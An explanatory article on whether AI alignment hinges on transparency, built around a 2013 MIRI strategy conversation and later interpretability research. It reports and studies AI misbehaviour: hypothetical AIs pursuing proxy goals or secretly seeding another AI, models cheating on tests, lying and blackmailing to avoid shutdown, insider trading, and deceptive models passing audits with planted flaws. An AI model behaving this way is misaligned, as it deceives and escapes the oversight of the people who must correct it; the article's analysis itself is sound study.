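# Whether AI alignment is easier because AI systems are easier to understand than expected

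## The 2013 conversation in which the claim was made

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users would want, even when the system is more capable than they are. People who work on the problem have long disagreed about how hard it is, and part of the disagreement concerns transparency, meaning how well people can understand what goes on inside a system. In October 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on alignment for more than a decade, said that if the problem turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, replied that this seemed to be the linchpin of their debate. Yudkowsky's remark raises the question of whether anyone can read the internals of a powerful AI system, and the separate question of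 whether reading them would make alignment easier.

### Friendly AI and MIRI

In 2013 the usual name for the goal was "friendly AI". The phrase came from Yudkowsky, whose *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features he thought would produce a benevolent machine mind. By 2013 he was calling that design "crap". According to the Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, written mostly in 2014 or before, a friendly AI is a superintelligence that produces good outcomes rather than harmful ones, and it need not be personable or even sentient. Researchers began switching to "AI alignment" around 2015.

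When Yudkowsky talked about friendly AI being easier than he expected, he was using the older, demanding definition of the term. He meant a machine far more intelligent than people and able to redesign itself, whose goals would have to stay good through every redesign.

He worked on this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000 and formerly called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI (2013) announced the new name that January, after Singularity University acquired the institute's conference and the two organisations agreed to end the confusion between their names.

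### What there is to read inside a neural network

Nearly all the AI systems whose transparency people now argue about are artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Aalto University's *Basics of neural networks* has an exercise with about the smallest network possible, with one input neuron and one output neuron. The connection between them has a strength, or weight, of 0.5, and the output neuron adds a constant, or bias, of 2. It returns the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

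If the input is 4, the neuron computes 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, and this result is its activation. If the input is −10, the sum is −3, so the activation is 0. The activation depends on the input, while the weight and the bias, which are the network's parameters, stay fixed after training.

Bigger networks repeat the same step. The network in 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?* has two layers of 16 neurons between input and output. Every neuron in the first of these layers influences every neuron in the second, which takes 256 weights and 16 biases. According to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*, a language model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion such numbers, which together encode what it has learned about language and the world.

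Anyone who has the file can print every parameter, and every activation while the network runs, but the numbers come with no explanation of what they mean. A person can state exactly what the one-neuron network does, but can learn almost nothing from the same kind of printout for a network with billions of parameters. This is what people mean when they call neural networks opaque, or "black boxes".

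### Testing from outside and looking inside

In August 2013, two months before the conversation, MIRI's executive director Luke Muehlhauser published the essay *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. It summarised a view that he considered common but was careful not to call a consensus. On this view, testing a system from outside gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, and inspecting how it works allows further checks. But many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent. Neural networks are hard to interpret, but they usually predict better than decision trees, rule systems and linear models, which are easy to interpret.

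Why would inspection add anything, if the tests are good? A reader who commented on the version that Muehlhauser posted to the forum LessWrong, also titled *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, gave a neat example. Quicksort is a standard method for putting lists in order. Test it on 1,000 long random lists and it will probably look fast every time. A few rare lists make it extremely slow, though, and an attacker who reads the code can construct one. (Another commenter objected that a competent tester would not stop at random lists, which is fair, but a competent tester knows which lists to try because somebody once looked inside.)

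In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined a case closer to alignment. A bank uses a learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval and hides each applicant's race from it. Even so, the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. When ten equally qualified people submit test applications, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. This outside test can show the bias but not its cause. If the algorithm is a decision tree, an auditor may be able to find that it relies on whether applicants were born in or used to live in poor areas. If it is a complicated neural network, finding the cause may be nearly impossible.

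Inspecting a system does not always lead to understanding it, however. In MIRI's *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, Armando Tacchella, a computer scientist at the University of Genoa, described how he and Luca Pulina had proved facts about a small trained network. They replaced the network with a coarser mathematical approximation that takes ranges of inputs and returns ranges wide enough to include every output the real network could produce. A solver then checked whether the approximation's outputs always stayed within set limits. If they did, the real network's outputs did too. If the solver found a violation, the researchers tried it on the real network, and if only the approximation produced it, they refined the approximation and started again. The method can yield a guarantee over every permitted input, which testing would not give. When Muehlhauser asked whether it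 made the network more transparent, Tacchella said that it gave no insight into which neuron carried out which rule.

A proof that a system's outputs stay between two numbers works where somebody can write down the limits in advance. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that nobody can do this for a general intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, made moves that its programmers could not predict, but they could trust that its moves tended towards winning. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote that people would have to verify what a machine is trying to do if it acts across thousands of unforeseen situations. A proof about the range of its outputs does not help much with that.

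Muehlhauser also listed doubts about the common view. A system of 200 logical rules may be easier to read than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but he did not know whether this would still be true with 100,000 rules or nodes. He also did not know how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the tools people use to inspect it. Those tools came up repeatedly in the October conversation.

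### The conversation of 27 October 2013

Five people met to argue about MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at MIRI and Muehlhauser ran it. Holden Karnofsky was co-CEO of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Jacob Steinhardt was a computer science graduate student at Stanford, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI recorded much of the discussion, then edited and paraphrased the transcript for clarity, brevity and privacy. The result, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), is 62 pages long, and the argument about transparency begins on page 27.

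Karnofsky and Amodei had been sceptical for years. In a phone call with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute, Amodei said that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were ideas so vague that they would most likely not apply to whatever actually happened (GiveWell 2011). In emails after the call, Karnofsky suggested an AI that would work like Google Maps, in which the user states a goal, the program displays a plan, and the user decides whether to follow it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) turned this into a distinction between a "tool", which displays the best action it has calculated, and an "agent", which takes that action. He argued that people would be able to see the reasoning of a generally intelligent tool, and would have no reason to fear that it was deliberately misleading them.

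Early in the meeting, Yudkowsky gave his reason for caring about internals. He described an AI that makes people happy, and can do so only by making them smile. Its programmers watch this work 10,000 times. Then the AI becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly, and it tiles the world with tiny smiling faces. In his account, the AI had always understood the difference between smiles and happiness, but the programmers had misunderstood the AI because they had statistics about its behaviour and no knowledge of its goal. Steinhardt and Amodei thought such an AI would be strangely badly made. Yudkowsky answered that the less transparent the internals are, the more can break without anyone foreseeing it. He thought it was nice to know that a system had recognised the last 1,000 cats, but he wanted programmers to be able to look inside and identify the parameter responsible.

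The main exchange began with a hypothetical case about malaria. People ask an AI for code to run a protein facility, to help cure the disease. The AI supplies code that also contains the seed of a second, small AI, which will reach the same goal by another route. The first AI doesn't exactly conceal this, but its explanation is too hard to follow, and the people go ahead anyway.

Amodei objected that this is exactly what tools for printing out internal state are for. For the story to end badly, the tools would have to be unclear, or would have to treat the building of a second AI as a minor detail, and anyone who had built them that way would have made a serious mistake about what mattered. Yudkowsky replied that the printout might simply be too difficult to understand. Nothing in it would say "seed AI". It would say "malaria curing efficiency modulator". (One of the commenters on Muehlhauser's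 essay had made a similar complaint about ordinary software: reviewers who can see the names and comments in a program believe them, and stop testing.)

Amodei did not think the difference between a protein facility and an AI was so subtle that a sensible printout would miss it. He added that even if the label was misleading, people reading a printout of the AI's forecasts should notice the plan, since the future with the small AI in it would at some point diverge from the future without it. Yudkowsky granted that people checking forecasts would catch some errors, unless somebody had stopped the AI from looking more than a year ahead. Steinhardt asked why anyone would do that. Yudkowsky replied that they would think it safer, because the AI could then have no long-term plans. He thought that precautions of this kind tended to contradict one another, and he compared blocking dangers one at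 a time to whack-a-mole. Powerful systems with very different final goals would share many of the same intermediate goals, he argued, and new dangers would keep appearing as old ones were blocked.

Yudkowsky then conceded that the whole problem could be easier than he expected if an AI's concepts turned out to be more naturally transparent than he thought they would be, and if the system had only a few high-level goals, all of them highly legible.

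Steinhardt wondered why the AI's concepts had to be transparent when its predictions might be enough. He could not see into Yudkowsky's concepts either, yet the two of them could talk. Yudkowsky replied that they had the same kind of visual and auditory cortex and spoke the same language. He worried that an AI's explanations would all have to pass through some goal-directed process of its own. In his example, people ask the AI what goals it pursued that day, but there are millions, and the one they pick is gibberish. A translation runs to five pages because it has to explain all the concepts first. When they ask instead about the world in 20 years, the AI predicts that nano-machines will have consumed the Earth. Amodei said that people would reject such a plan and switch the machine off. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the AI predicted that switching it off would bring the same outcome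 a year sooner. Amodei answered that believing this would require very high confidence in the AI's concepts, values and honesty.

Much of the dispute depends on whether people or the AI itself must interpret the AI's internal state. Amodei was assuming that people would have instruments to read that state directly, in which case a harmless-sounding label would be only a nuisance. But if the AI has to translate its own state into English, the explanation is another output of the system under suspicion, and reading it is a form of outside testing. Neither man made this distinction explicit, and in 2013 neither could point to an instrument that would read the state directly.

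Deep Blue brought things to a head. Yudkowsky used it as an example of a machine that beat Kasparov with nothing like Kasparov's reasoning. Amodei doubted that it was so opaque. The program searches a tree of moves and replies, and a person can look at the tree and summarise which move it favours, which responses it takes seriously and how it intends to meet them. "Sure, to some extent," said Yudkowsky, and then made the remark that this whole subject goes back to: if friendly AI was much easier than he expected, "it will be because it's easier to do transparency than I think." Amodei said that this seemed to be the centre of what they were debating, "the linchpin point". (He returned to the subject in a 2025 essay, by then as head of Anthropic.)

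### How hard it is, and how hard anyone will try

Karnofsky immediately split the point in two. How difficult will transparency be? And how interested will developers be in it by default?

Yudkowsky thought developers' interest in transparency would depend mostly on how hard it was to achieve. If it were easy enough, nobody would need persuading, because programs are easier to write when the programmer understands them. But given the history of AI, he was not very hopeful. He said researchers first look for an algorithm that works and only then try to see inside it. When that proves hard, they give up and use the algorithm anyway. Steinhardt disagreed. In his experience, getting a system to work and understanding it went together, since nobody gets a system working without debugging it, and debugging requires some idea of what is going on.

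They also disagreed about simple cases. Yudkowsky gave a single decision tree as an example of something a person can just read, and said that combining many trees to improve accuracy makes them harder to read. Steinhardt replied that even one tree may split the data along a boundary that means nothing to a human.

The five participants talked about chess programs, route planners, expert systems and machine vision, and none had language models in mind. Steinhardt did sketch a machine that could answer questions in English, but it worked by turning each question into a logical and probabilistic formula and consulting a database. Yudkowsky thought neural networks had "lost", but Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then said that the newer kinds were less mysterious than the old ones, since researchers looked at the intermediate nodes to see what categories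 were forming, and that people in the field were now happy to have transparent internals. Steinhardt agreed. Yudkowsky's pessimistic account of how the field works has held up better than this optimistic account of where it stood in 2013, since developers went on to build the leading AI systems out of enormous neural networks, which they chose because they performed well and not because anyone could understand how they worked.

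Amodei responded to this agreement by suggesting that if the field already cared more about transparency than it had 20 years earlier, the remaining gap might not be so wide. He asked how much more emphasis it would take to make a good outcome much more likely, whether twice as much, ten times, or a hundred times. Yudkowsky would not give a number. He said more effort on transparency would not by itself produce friendly AI unless "the AI problem itself, qua AI, makes transparency easy."

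Amodei summed up the disagreement as being about how hard transparency is and how much people will emphasise it. Yudkowsky thought there were probably other points of disagreement, and mentioned the fragility of value, the thesis that an AI which gets 90 per cent of human values right may still produce a future worth almost nothing. So he never quite accepted that transparency was the linchpin. MIRI's published summary does not use the word "linchpin" and describes this passage much more plainly. According to the summary, Steinhardt and Amodei think it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI, and Yudkowsky thinks that internals are often opaque at first and become partly transparent only later.

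When the subject came up again after lunch, Karnofsky gave what he considered a good argument against his own Google Maps proposal. The printout may be too complicated for any human to understand, so people would need a second intelligent system to explain the first, and the second system might manipulate them too. He still thought that a readable printout was possible and that MIRI should be discussing it. Yudkowsky asked him whether anything could still go wrong if he had a machine that worked exactly as he wanted and was as transparent as he liked. Karnofsky said that the wrong person might get hold of it. Yudkowsky asked whether anything else could go wrong. Steinhardt objected that they were getting far ahead of themselves, the conversation moved on, and Yudkowsky never gave his own answer.

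## What the claim says and what it does not say

Yudkowsky said that if friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, easy transparency would be the reason. People usually argue about the converse, that if transparency is easy, alignment is easier. The first claim does not imply the second. A running coach can believe that if a weak runner wins the marathon, it will be because she trained hard, without believing that she will win if she trains hard.

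In the claims "alignment is easy" and "transparency is easy", "easy" means much easier than Yudkowsky expected in 2013. He already expected people to partly understand the inner workings of AI systems some time after building them, so the transparency claim requires more than a little progress.

In the Open Philanthropy transcript, he first called readable concepts and a few readable goals "one possible way" for the problem to be easier than he expected. Shortly afterwards he said that if the problem is much easier, "it will be because" of transparency. Only the first wording leaves room for other reasons. He introduced the second with "like I said", so he probably thought he was repeating himself.

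### An example with numbers

Yudkowsky attached no probabilities to any of this, so the ones here are purely illustrative. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that transparency is easy. If it is, they give alignment a 30 per cent chance of being easy, and if it isn't, 1 per cent. In the usual notation, where P(A|T) means the probability of A given T:

P(A) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.068

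P(T|A) = (0.2 × 0.3) / 0.068 ≈ 0.88

This person thinks alignment is probably hard, with about a 7 per cent chance that it is easy. They also think that if alignment is easy, there is an 88 per cent chance that transparency is easy too, so they could make a remark much like Yudkowsky's. If they then learn that transparency is easy, their estimate that alignment is easy rises to 30 per cent. That is a big change, but they still think alignment is probably hard.

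The two conditionals are connected, though, because learning T multiplies the probability of A by the same factor as learning A multiplies the probability of T. That factor is about 4.4 (0.3 / 0.068, or equivalently 0.88 / 0.2). So anyone who thinks that easy alignment would be a sign of easy transparency must also think that easy transparency is some evidence for easy alignment. How much it raises their probability of A depends on their starting probabilities. The factor can't exceed 1 / P(T), which is 5 here, so somebody who starts with a 6.8 per cent probability of A can get no higher than 34 per cent, even if they are certain that transparency is the only way alignment could be easy.

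The arithmetic also does not capture the "because" in the claim. A and T might go together because a third factor causes both. For example, if neural networks tend to form concepts much like human ones, people would find them easier to understand, and the networks might also learn human values more readily, without anyone using knowledge of their internals to instill those values. Finding that the networks were easy to understand would then be evidence that alignment is easier, but their being easy to understand would not be the cause.

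Something like the example happened in October 2026. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that most neurons in large language models are already readable. An OpenAI employee who goes by "roon" predicted that even Yudkowsky would have to lower his "p(doom)", his probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, thought Yudkowsky had lowered it slightly, "but not all that much". Yudkowsky had started out very pessimistic. In *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), a record of his debate that August with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, he says he expects "superalignment", the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be more or less beyond current human institutions. A small change of mind is roughly what the example would lead one to expect, but it would also fit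 someone who doubted Cammarata's evidence or thought that readable neurons were a long way from easy transparency.

### What makes transparency a crux

Amodei's word was "linchpin", but people in the same circles now usually say "crux". Sabien's *Double Crux* defines a crux for a belief as a second belief that supports it, where changing your mind about the second could change your mind about the first. A double crux is a statement that two people disagree about and that could change either one's mind about their original disagreement. In Sabien's example, an argument over school uniforms, the two sides have succeeded when they both accept that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should not if they don't. They may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but they now know that this is what they need to find out.

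Yudkowsky's statement means that alignment will be much easier than he thought only if transparency is easy. He didn't say that easy transparency would be enough. Earlier in the conversation, he had estimated that specifying what an AI should value was 10 per cent of the work. The other 90 per cent was building the rest of the AI so that those values would keep working as it improved itself.

Yudkowsky and Amodei never checked whether they agreed on the if-then statements. Suppose they had both accepted the 30 per cent and the 1 per cent in the example, and differed only in that Amodei thought transparency was 90 per cent likely to be easy. His estimate for easy alignment would have been 27 per cent, against Yudkowsky's 7. Anyone with an estimate above 30 per cent would have to disagree with Yudkowsky about something besides how hard transparency is. Transparency could therefore be a crux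 for both men and still explain only part of their disagreement.

Cruxes are useful for choosing what to study. Sabien points out that "Should schools have dress codes?" is hard to research because people have so many reasons for their answers, whereas researchers can measure whether dress codes affect student focus. Similarly, nobody in 2013 could run an experiment on whether a superintelligence would be easy to align, but anyone with a neural network could try to work out how it worked. That is a good reason to investigate transparency early.

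Even if transparency is a crux, it does not follow that most of the effort should go into achieving it. In the example, raising the chance of easy transparency from 20 to 40 per cent would raise the chance of easy alignment from 6.8 to 12.6 per cent. Working out what to do with readable internals, so that P(A|T) rose from 30 to 60 per cent, would raise it to 12.8 per cent instead. Finding some way to align opaque systems, so that P(A|not T) rose from 1 to 10 per cent, would raise it to 14 per cent. These results are nearly equal, so the choice would depend on which improvement took the least effort.

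If the nature of the AI problem determines how easy transparency is, as Yudkowsky thought, people would mainly learn from interpretability research how hard their situation is. That is worth knowing, but less valuable than changing the situation.

### Four levels of transparency

People who disagree about whether transparency is easy may have different kinds of understanding in mind. The malaria case from the 2013 conversation can illustrate four levels of understanding.

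| Level | What people can do | In the malaria case |
|---|---|---|
| Readable parts | Say what individual neurons or features stand for | They find a feature for malaria and another for protein folding |
| Readable computation | Follow how the parts combine to produce an output | They trace how the AI arrived at each piece of the code |
| Readable goals | Say what outcomes the system is working towards | They can tell whether it also wants to get a second AI running |
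| A complete account | Show that they have missed nothing important | They can rule out a further goal in the parts nobody has explained |

Progress at one level doesn't necessarily bring progress at another. Somebody might label every feature in a network without knowing what goals the network has, if any. Conversely, people often know what a colleague wants without knowing anything about the colleague's neurons.

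Judging by his wording, Yudkowsky seems to mean readable goals, and only a few of them. In MIRI's (2014) summary of the conversation, he requires a "transparent utility function", meaning a readable rule for how the system ranks outcomes.

The focus is on goals rather than beliefs because, as Yudkowsky says in the transcript from Open Philanthropy, "reality bites back" when beliefs are wrong. If an AI starts to think that things fall upwards, its predictions fail, and the parts of it that still work can detect the error. If a cosmic ray flips a bit and the AI begins to learn the opposite of what its evidence shows, it soon stops functioning. But if something changes a tenth of its goals, no prediction fails, and the other nine tenths have no way to detect the change. Yudkowsky was therefore less worried that an AI would misunderstand the world than that programmers would misunderstand the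 AI. On this argument, people can tolerate fairly opaque beliefs because the world will expose many of the errors, but they would have to inspect the AI's goals themselves.

Whether the condition that the goals be few is met depends partly on the AI, as well as on the tools used to study it. Better tools might make a million goals readable one at a time, but they would not reduce the number, and nobody could review a million. To know that a system has only a few goals, people also need some assurance that they have found them all, and that requires at least part of a complete account of the system.

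So even if the parts turn out to be very easy to read, that would not meet Yudkowsky's condition, though it would be evidence that he was too pessimistic about the first step.

### Would clear predictions be enough?

Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky was asking for too much, since it might be enough for an AI's predictions to be transparent even if its concepts were not. He added that an AI unable to communicate with people would not be very interesting, which suggests that developers would have to make its answers intelligible whether or not they cared about safety.

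If people could count on an AI to answer honestly about what a plan would lead to, they could turn down any plan with a terrible outcome without knowing how the AI represented it. Similarly, a patient can use a doctor's prognosis without sharing the doctor's concepts, and can judge the doctor by how earlier patients fared. A question like "Will there still be a sky in 20 years?" is also much easier to understand than a list of an alien mind's goals.

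Steinhardt could fill in what Yudkowsky left unsaid because the two men shared a language and the same kind of brain, and nobody could count on doing that with an AI. Yudkowsky worried more that every explanation from the AI would have to pass through a goal-directed process.

In Yudkowsky's nano-machine example, the AI might explain that humans were going to destroy the Earth, or that it would be "involved in the causal pathway" but wasn't planning the destruction. Both explanations fit the same forecast, so people could know what will happen without knowing whether the AI is working towards it. To find out, they would need to know the AI's goals, which Steinhardt had hoped would be unnecessary.

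The other difficulty is honesty, because an AI could build up a perfect record on questions that people can check and then mislead them on the one question where doing so would help it. Yudkowsky argued similarly that success in 10,000 simulated trials does not guarantee success in the real world, because the real-world trial is not drawn from the same distribution. Steinhardt proposed that designers start with a set of allowed actions that includes nothing manipulative. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could draw that boundary, because he thought "manipulation" was not a natural category and that manipulating people would be useful for almost any goal.

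These difficulties are much smaller if people can read the AI's predictions from its internal state without its help. Steinhardt would then be right that clear forecasts could rule out many bad plans, but people would still need a kind of transparency, into the AI's beliefs instead of its goals.

### Other reasons alignment might be easy

The second wording of Yudkowsky's conditional is true only if there is no other likely way for alignment to be easy. In the example, the chance of easy alignment if transparency is not easy is 1 per cent. If that chance were 10 per cent and the other inputs stayed the same, P(T|A) would fall from 88 per cent to 43 per cent. Easy transparency would still be good news, since it would raise the chance of easy alignment from 14 to 30 per cent. But if alignment did turn out to be easy, transparency would probably not be the reason. With these inputs, P(T|A) drops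 below 50 per cent once the chance of easy alignment without easy transparency exceeds 7.5 per cent.

Yudkowsky also said he would be "much more optimistic" that civilisation would cope if he expected a series of AI disasters of gradually increasing size, which people could plot on neat charts. He did not expect this, because he thought an AI that could improve itself would very quickly become enormously capable, and that later problems would be unlike the earlier ones. According to MIRI's summary, Karnofsky made a related proposal to leave the hardest problems until better "tool" AIs exist to help with them. Yudkowsky replied that there might not be enough time by then, and that AIs which were both that helpful and safe might be hard to build.

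Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was counting on several chances for things to go well when he spoke to the research group AI Impacts in August 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he calls them "saving throws", after the dice rolls that can rescue a player in a role-playing game. There might be no serious problem, or developers might cope with it just by trying, or researchers might solve it on paper in advance, or people might decline to build systems that would destroy what they value. He admitted that these chances were not independent, since a civilisation incompetent enough to fail at one would be more likely to fail at the others, but partial success at one could also make up for weakness at another. He was also hopeful about interpretability, as one method among several.

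AI companies have since had much practice at learning from failures that they survived. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Jan Leike of Anthropic describes models of the previous year or so that cheated on software tests, lied often, or were willing in test scenarios to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. His team measured such behaviour with an AI auditor that tries to provoke it and an AI judge that scores the result, then changed the training data. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the kind of misbehaviour that included blackmail fell to essentially zero. Transparency helped the team check this result. They looked inside the models to estimate how much they were behaving well because they had noticed that they were being tested, and Leike's best guess was that noticing had a fairly minor effect. He credits most of the improvement to simple changes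 in training.

This is evidence that alignment can improve a lot while the internals stay mostly opaque. But such improvement depends on people noticing each failure and on the failure doing no lasting damage. Leike calls the present situation "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once models act in ways that people cannot follow, he expects that much of the current approach will no longer work in the same way, and he says that alignment of superintelligence is unsolved. He plans to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research, while people can still check its work, and have it take over the problem. This is close to what Karnofsky wanted in 2013, and Yudkowsky's answer about time still applies, because Leike warns that automated research may speed up AI progress and leave little time to solve alignment.

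A different possibility is that AI systems absorb human values from their training data. The five men touched on this in 2013. Amodei suggested that AI designs might develop without ever moving far from the "human cluster" of values, and Yudkowsky was very sceptical. Steinhardt thought that an AI would learn a concept of what people really want, because it would need one to predict them, but that nothing would connect the concept to its actions. Yudkowsky doubted that it would even learn the concept. He said that an AI that learned what people approve of would also learn all the ways of fooling them into approving, because both help it predict what they will do.

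In 2020 John Wentworth argued in *Alignment By Default* that a powerful system trained only to find patterns in data might learn human values, and that ordinary AI development had perhaps a 10 per cent chance of producing aligned AI this way. By late 2025 a researcher writing as agarriga was fairly convinced that alignment by default was happening. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that language models learn what is good and bad from human text, and that a little further training is enough to push them towards the good. One piece of evidence is a test in which a model plays a stock trader whose colleagues hint that it should trade on inside information. The model often does so, but almost never when its instructions strongly discourage such behaviour. It seems to have known that the trade was wrong and guessed that its bosses wanted it anyway.

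Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agrees about current models but draws a different conclusion from them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Evhub, 2025), he considers most of them "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection over what an average person would want, but he is still very worried about future models.

Transparency is also part of the case for this more optimistic view. Agarriga says that people can read the reasoning models write out before they act, and have not found them plotting to take over. This is a reply to the objection that today's models behave well only because they are too weak to get away with anything else. If Agarriga is right, reading the models' reasoning is an important part of how people know the models are well behaved, though it is not what made them so.

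Yudkowsky's second wording therefore looks wrong for the language models of 2025. These models behaved better than his 2013 arguments would have suggested, and training contributed more to this than any understanding of their internals. But he was talking about a machine far more intelligent than people, and neither Leike nor Hubinger thinks anyone yet knows how to align one.

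## The case that transparency is attainable and would do much of the work

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei made the optimists' case. He argued that many of the risks of AI come from nobody understanding how the systems work, and that researchers had a real chance of changing that before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. He wanted the equivalent of a very precise MRI scan for AI models. This would work only if people could read what goes on inside a large network and if what they read helped them align it. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, had been working on both problems for years.

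### What an experimenter can do to a network

Anyone who runs a neural network on their own computer can record every activation, rerun the same input, and change any part to see what happens. Neuroscientists cannot do this with a brain. They can usually record only a small fraction of an animal's neurons at once, and by the second trial the animal may have learned something from the first. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the simple version of the optimists' reasoning. An AI is a set of simulated neurons, and the person running it can see all of them and how they connect, so it should be possible to reverse-engineer the AI.

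Changing a network's activations is often more informative than recording them. If a pattern of activations appears whenever a model writes about the Golden Gate Bridge, it may be a cause of what the model writes or only a by-product. Anthropic's researchers found such a pattern and amplified it. The resulting model, "Golden Gate Claude", kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations, so the pattern was evidently a cause.

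Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reported that Olah hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who study how proteins and other parts of a cell interact. They already knew how to trace circuits in large systems that nobody had designed, and they would find experiments on networks much easier to run. (Hubinger wrote this after long exchanges with Olah, but warned that it was his own interpretation of what Olah believed.)

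Access to a network's parameters lets researchers quickly test guesses about what its parts do. The parameters are baffling on their own, even in full, and testing guesses only helps if the parts do things that a person could guess.

### From confused concepts to crisp ones

Olah hoped for something like compilation in reverse. A compiler turns code that people can read into machine instructions that hardly anyone can, and Olah wanted to turn a trained network back into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but he thought it would be faithful to the network and that people could understand it. This would come close to a complete account of the network, the most demanding of the four levels of transparency. Much other interpretability research only tried to approximate what networks do in particular cases.

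His reason was that networks seem to learn meaningful features. In one image network that Amodei describes, the neuron that responds to cars takes input from neurons that respond to wheels underneath. Olah's team found that many image networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the two. Training might produce such parts because they are reusable. A wheel detector helps to recognise cars, buses and bicycles, so a network that learns wheels once has more room for other things. If the same circuit appears in many networks, researchers don't have to work it out from scratch each time.

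Amodei himself raises the obvious objection that nothing in training optimises a network to be understandable to people. A part of the network can be very reusable and still represent something people have no word for.

Olah also had a conjecture about how interpretability changes as models become more powerful, which he liked to draw as a curve. The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to interpret. A linear regression might predict the price of a house by multiplying its floor area and age by fixed numbers and adding the results, and anyone can see from those numbers how much each factor matters. The curve then falls as models get larger and messier. Olah theorized that these models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that don't quite match anything real.

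After that, the curve rises again. More powerful models have room for the proper concepts, which makes the models clearer. Olah gave the example of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, which was easier to interpret than AlexNet, from 2012. He expected the improvement to continue until models reached roughly human-level performance. Beyond that point the curve falls again, because the models' concepts, though still crisp, become increasingly alien.

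Hubinger thought the second fall might only reflect the limits of a human reader. If AI systems helped the reader, interpretability might level off at a high level or even keep improving. Without such help, he thought it should be useful for AI up to about human level, but perhaps not far beyond. How much that helps depends on how quickly AI passes the human level. Yudkowsky expected this to happen very fast. Christiano told AI Impacts in 2019 that he only wanted to create something slightly smarter than people, which would then help to make something slightly smarter again. He compared this to breeding an animal a little smarter than humans that was also docile and friendly, which he thought might work. He thought MIRI's researchers expected the process to break down gradually over the generations.

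The evidence for the rising part of the curve came from image classifiers, and language models at first seemed to contradict it. In 2021, Anthropic's researchers could interpret some neurons in language models immediately, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of words and concepts. Amodei attributed this to superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. In Olah's 2019 theory, models are hard to interpret when their concepts are confused, and the remedy is a better model. If the concepts are clear but overlap, researchers need a better tool instead. Anthropic's tool, the sparse autoencoder, found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might have a billion concepts or more, so this was perhaps 3 per cent of them.

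If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable after all, that would fit the rising part of Olah's curve much better. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, thought the first reactions to Cammarata's claim were overblown but that it made the problem look substantially easier. But the curve's second fall may also be close. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain. AI doesn't reach human level in every domain at once, so a model could have familiar concepts of tax law and alien concepts of topology.

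Christiano gave AI Impacts a reason to discount the slow progress of the early years, though he was talking about alignment as a whole. He said that many randomly chosen algorithmic problems are impossible, but that many of the possible ones take a year to solve, and many of the rest take 10 or 100 years. Problems that are possible but enormously hard are rare. He had often tried a problem a few times, got nowhere, and seen it solved after ten years of work. He added that this applies best to cleanly stated problems, and that messier ones are more likely to need a lot of effort. Reading a network with a billion concepts seems like a messy problem, so his argument may apply less well to it.

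### A second chance before release

If people can read networks fairly well, they can audit them, which Olah considered the most important use of interpretability. Before releasing an AI, its developers would examine it with every interpretability tool they have to check whether it learned the right thing. If it learned a dangerous substitute, they would throw it away and train another. Hubinger calls this a "mulligan", a golfer's word for a free second shot. In Yudkowsky's example of the AI that tiles the world with smiling faces, the programmers would find out, while the AI was still too weak to do any harm, that it was pursuing smiles.

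Olah's team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for example to make it classify any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to work out the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the pictures the network got wrong. The team wanted methods that would catch problems reliably rather than by luck. Anthropic later ran a similar exercise with a language model, and several of the teams looking for the planted flaw found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

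Hubinger added a proviso that auditing helps as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools. That leaves out the case that worries people most. Suppose that 100 training runs would produce 10 good models, 88 bad ones that the audit catches, and 2 deceptive ones that pass it. Developers who keep training until a model passes will end up with one of the 12 that can pass, 2 of which are deceptive. Auditing therefore cuts the chance of releasing a bad model from 90 per cent to about 17 per cent, but it raises the chance of releasing a deceptive one from 2 per cent to about 17 per cent.

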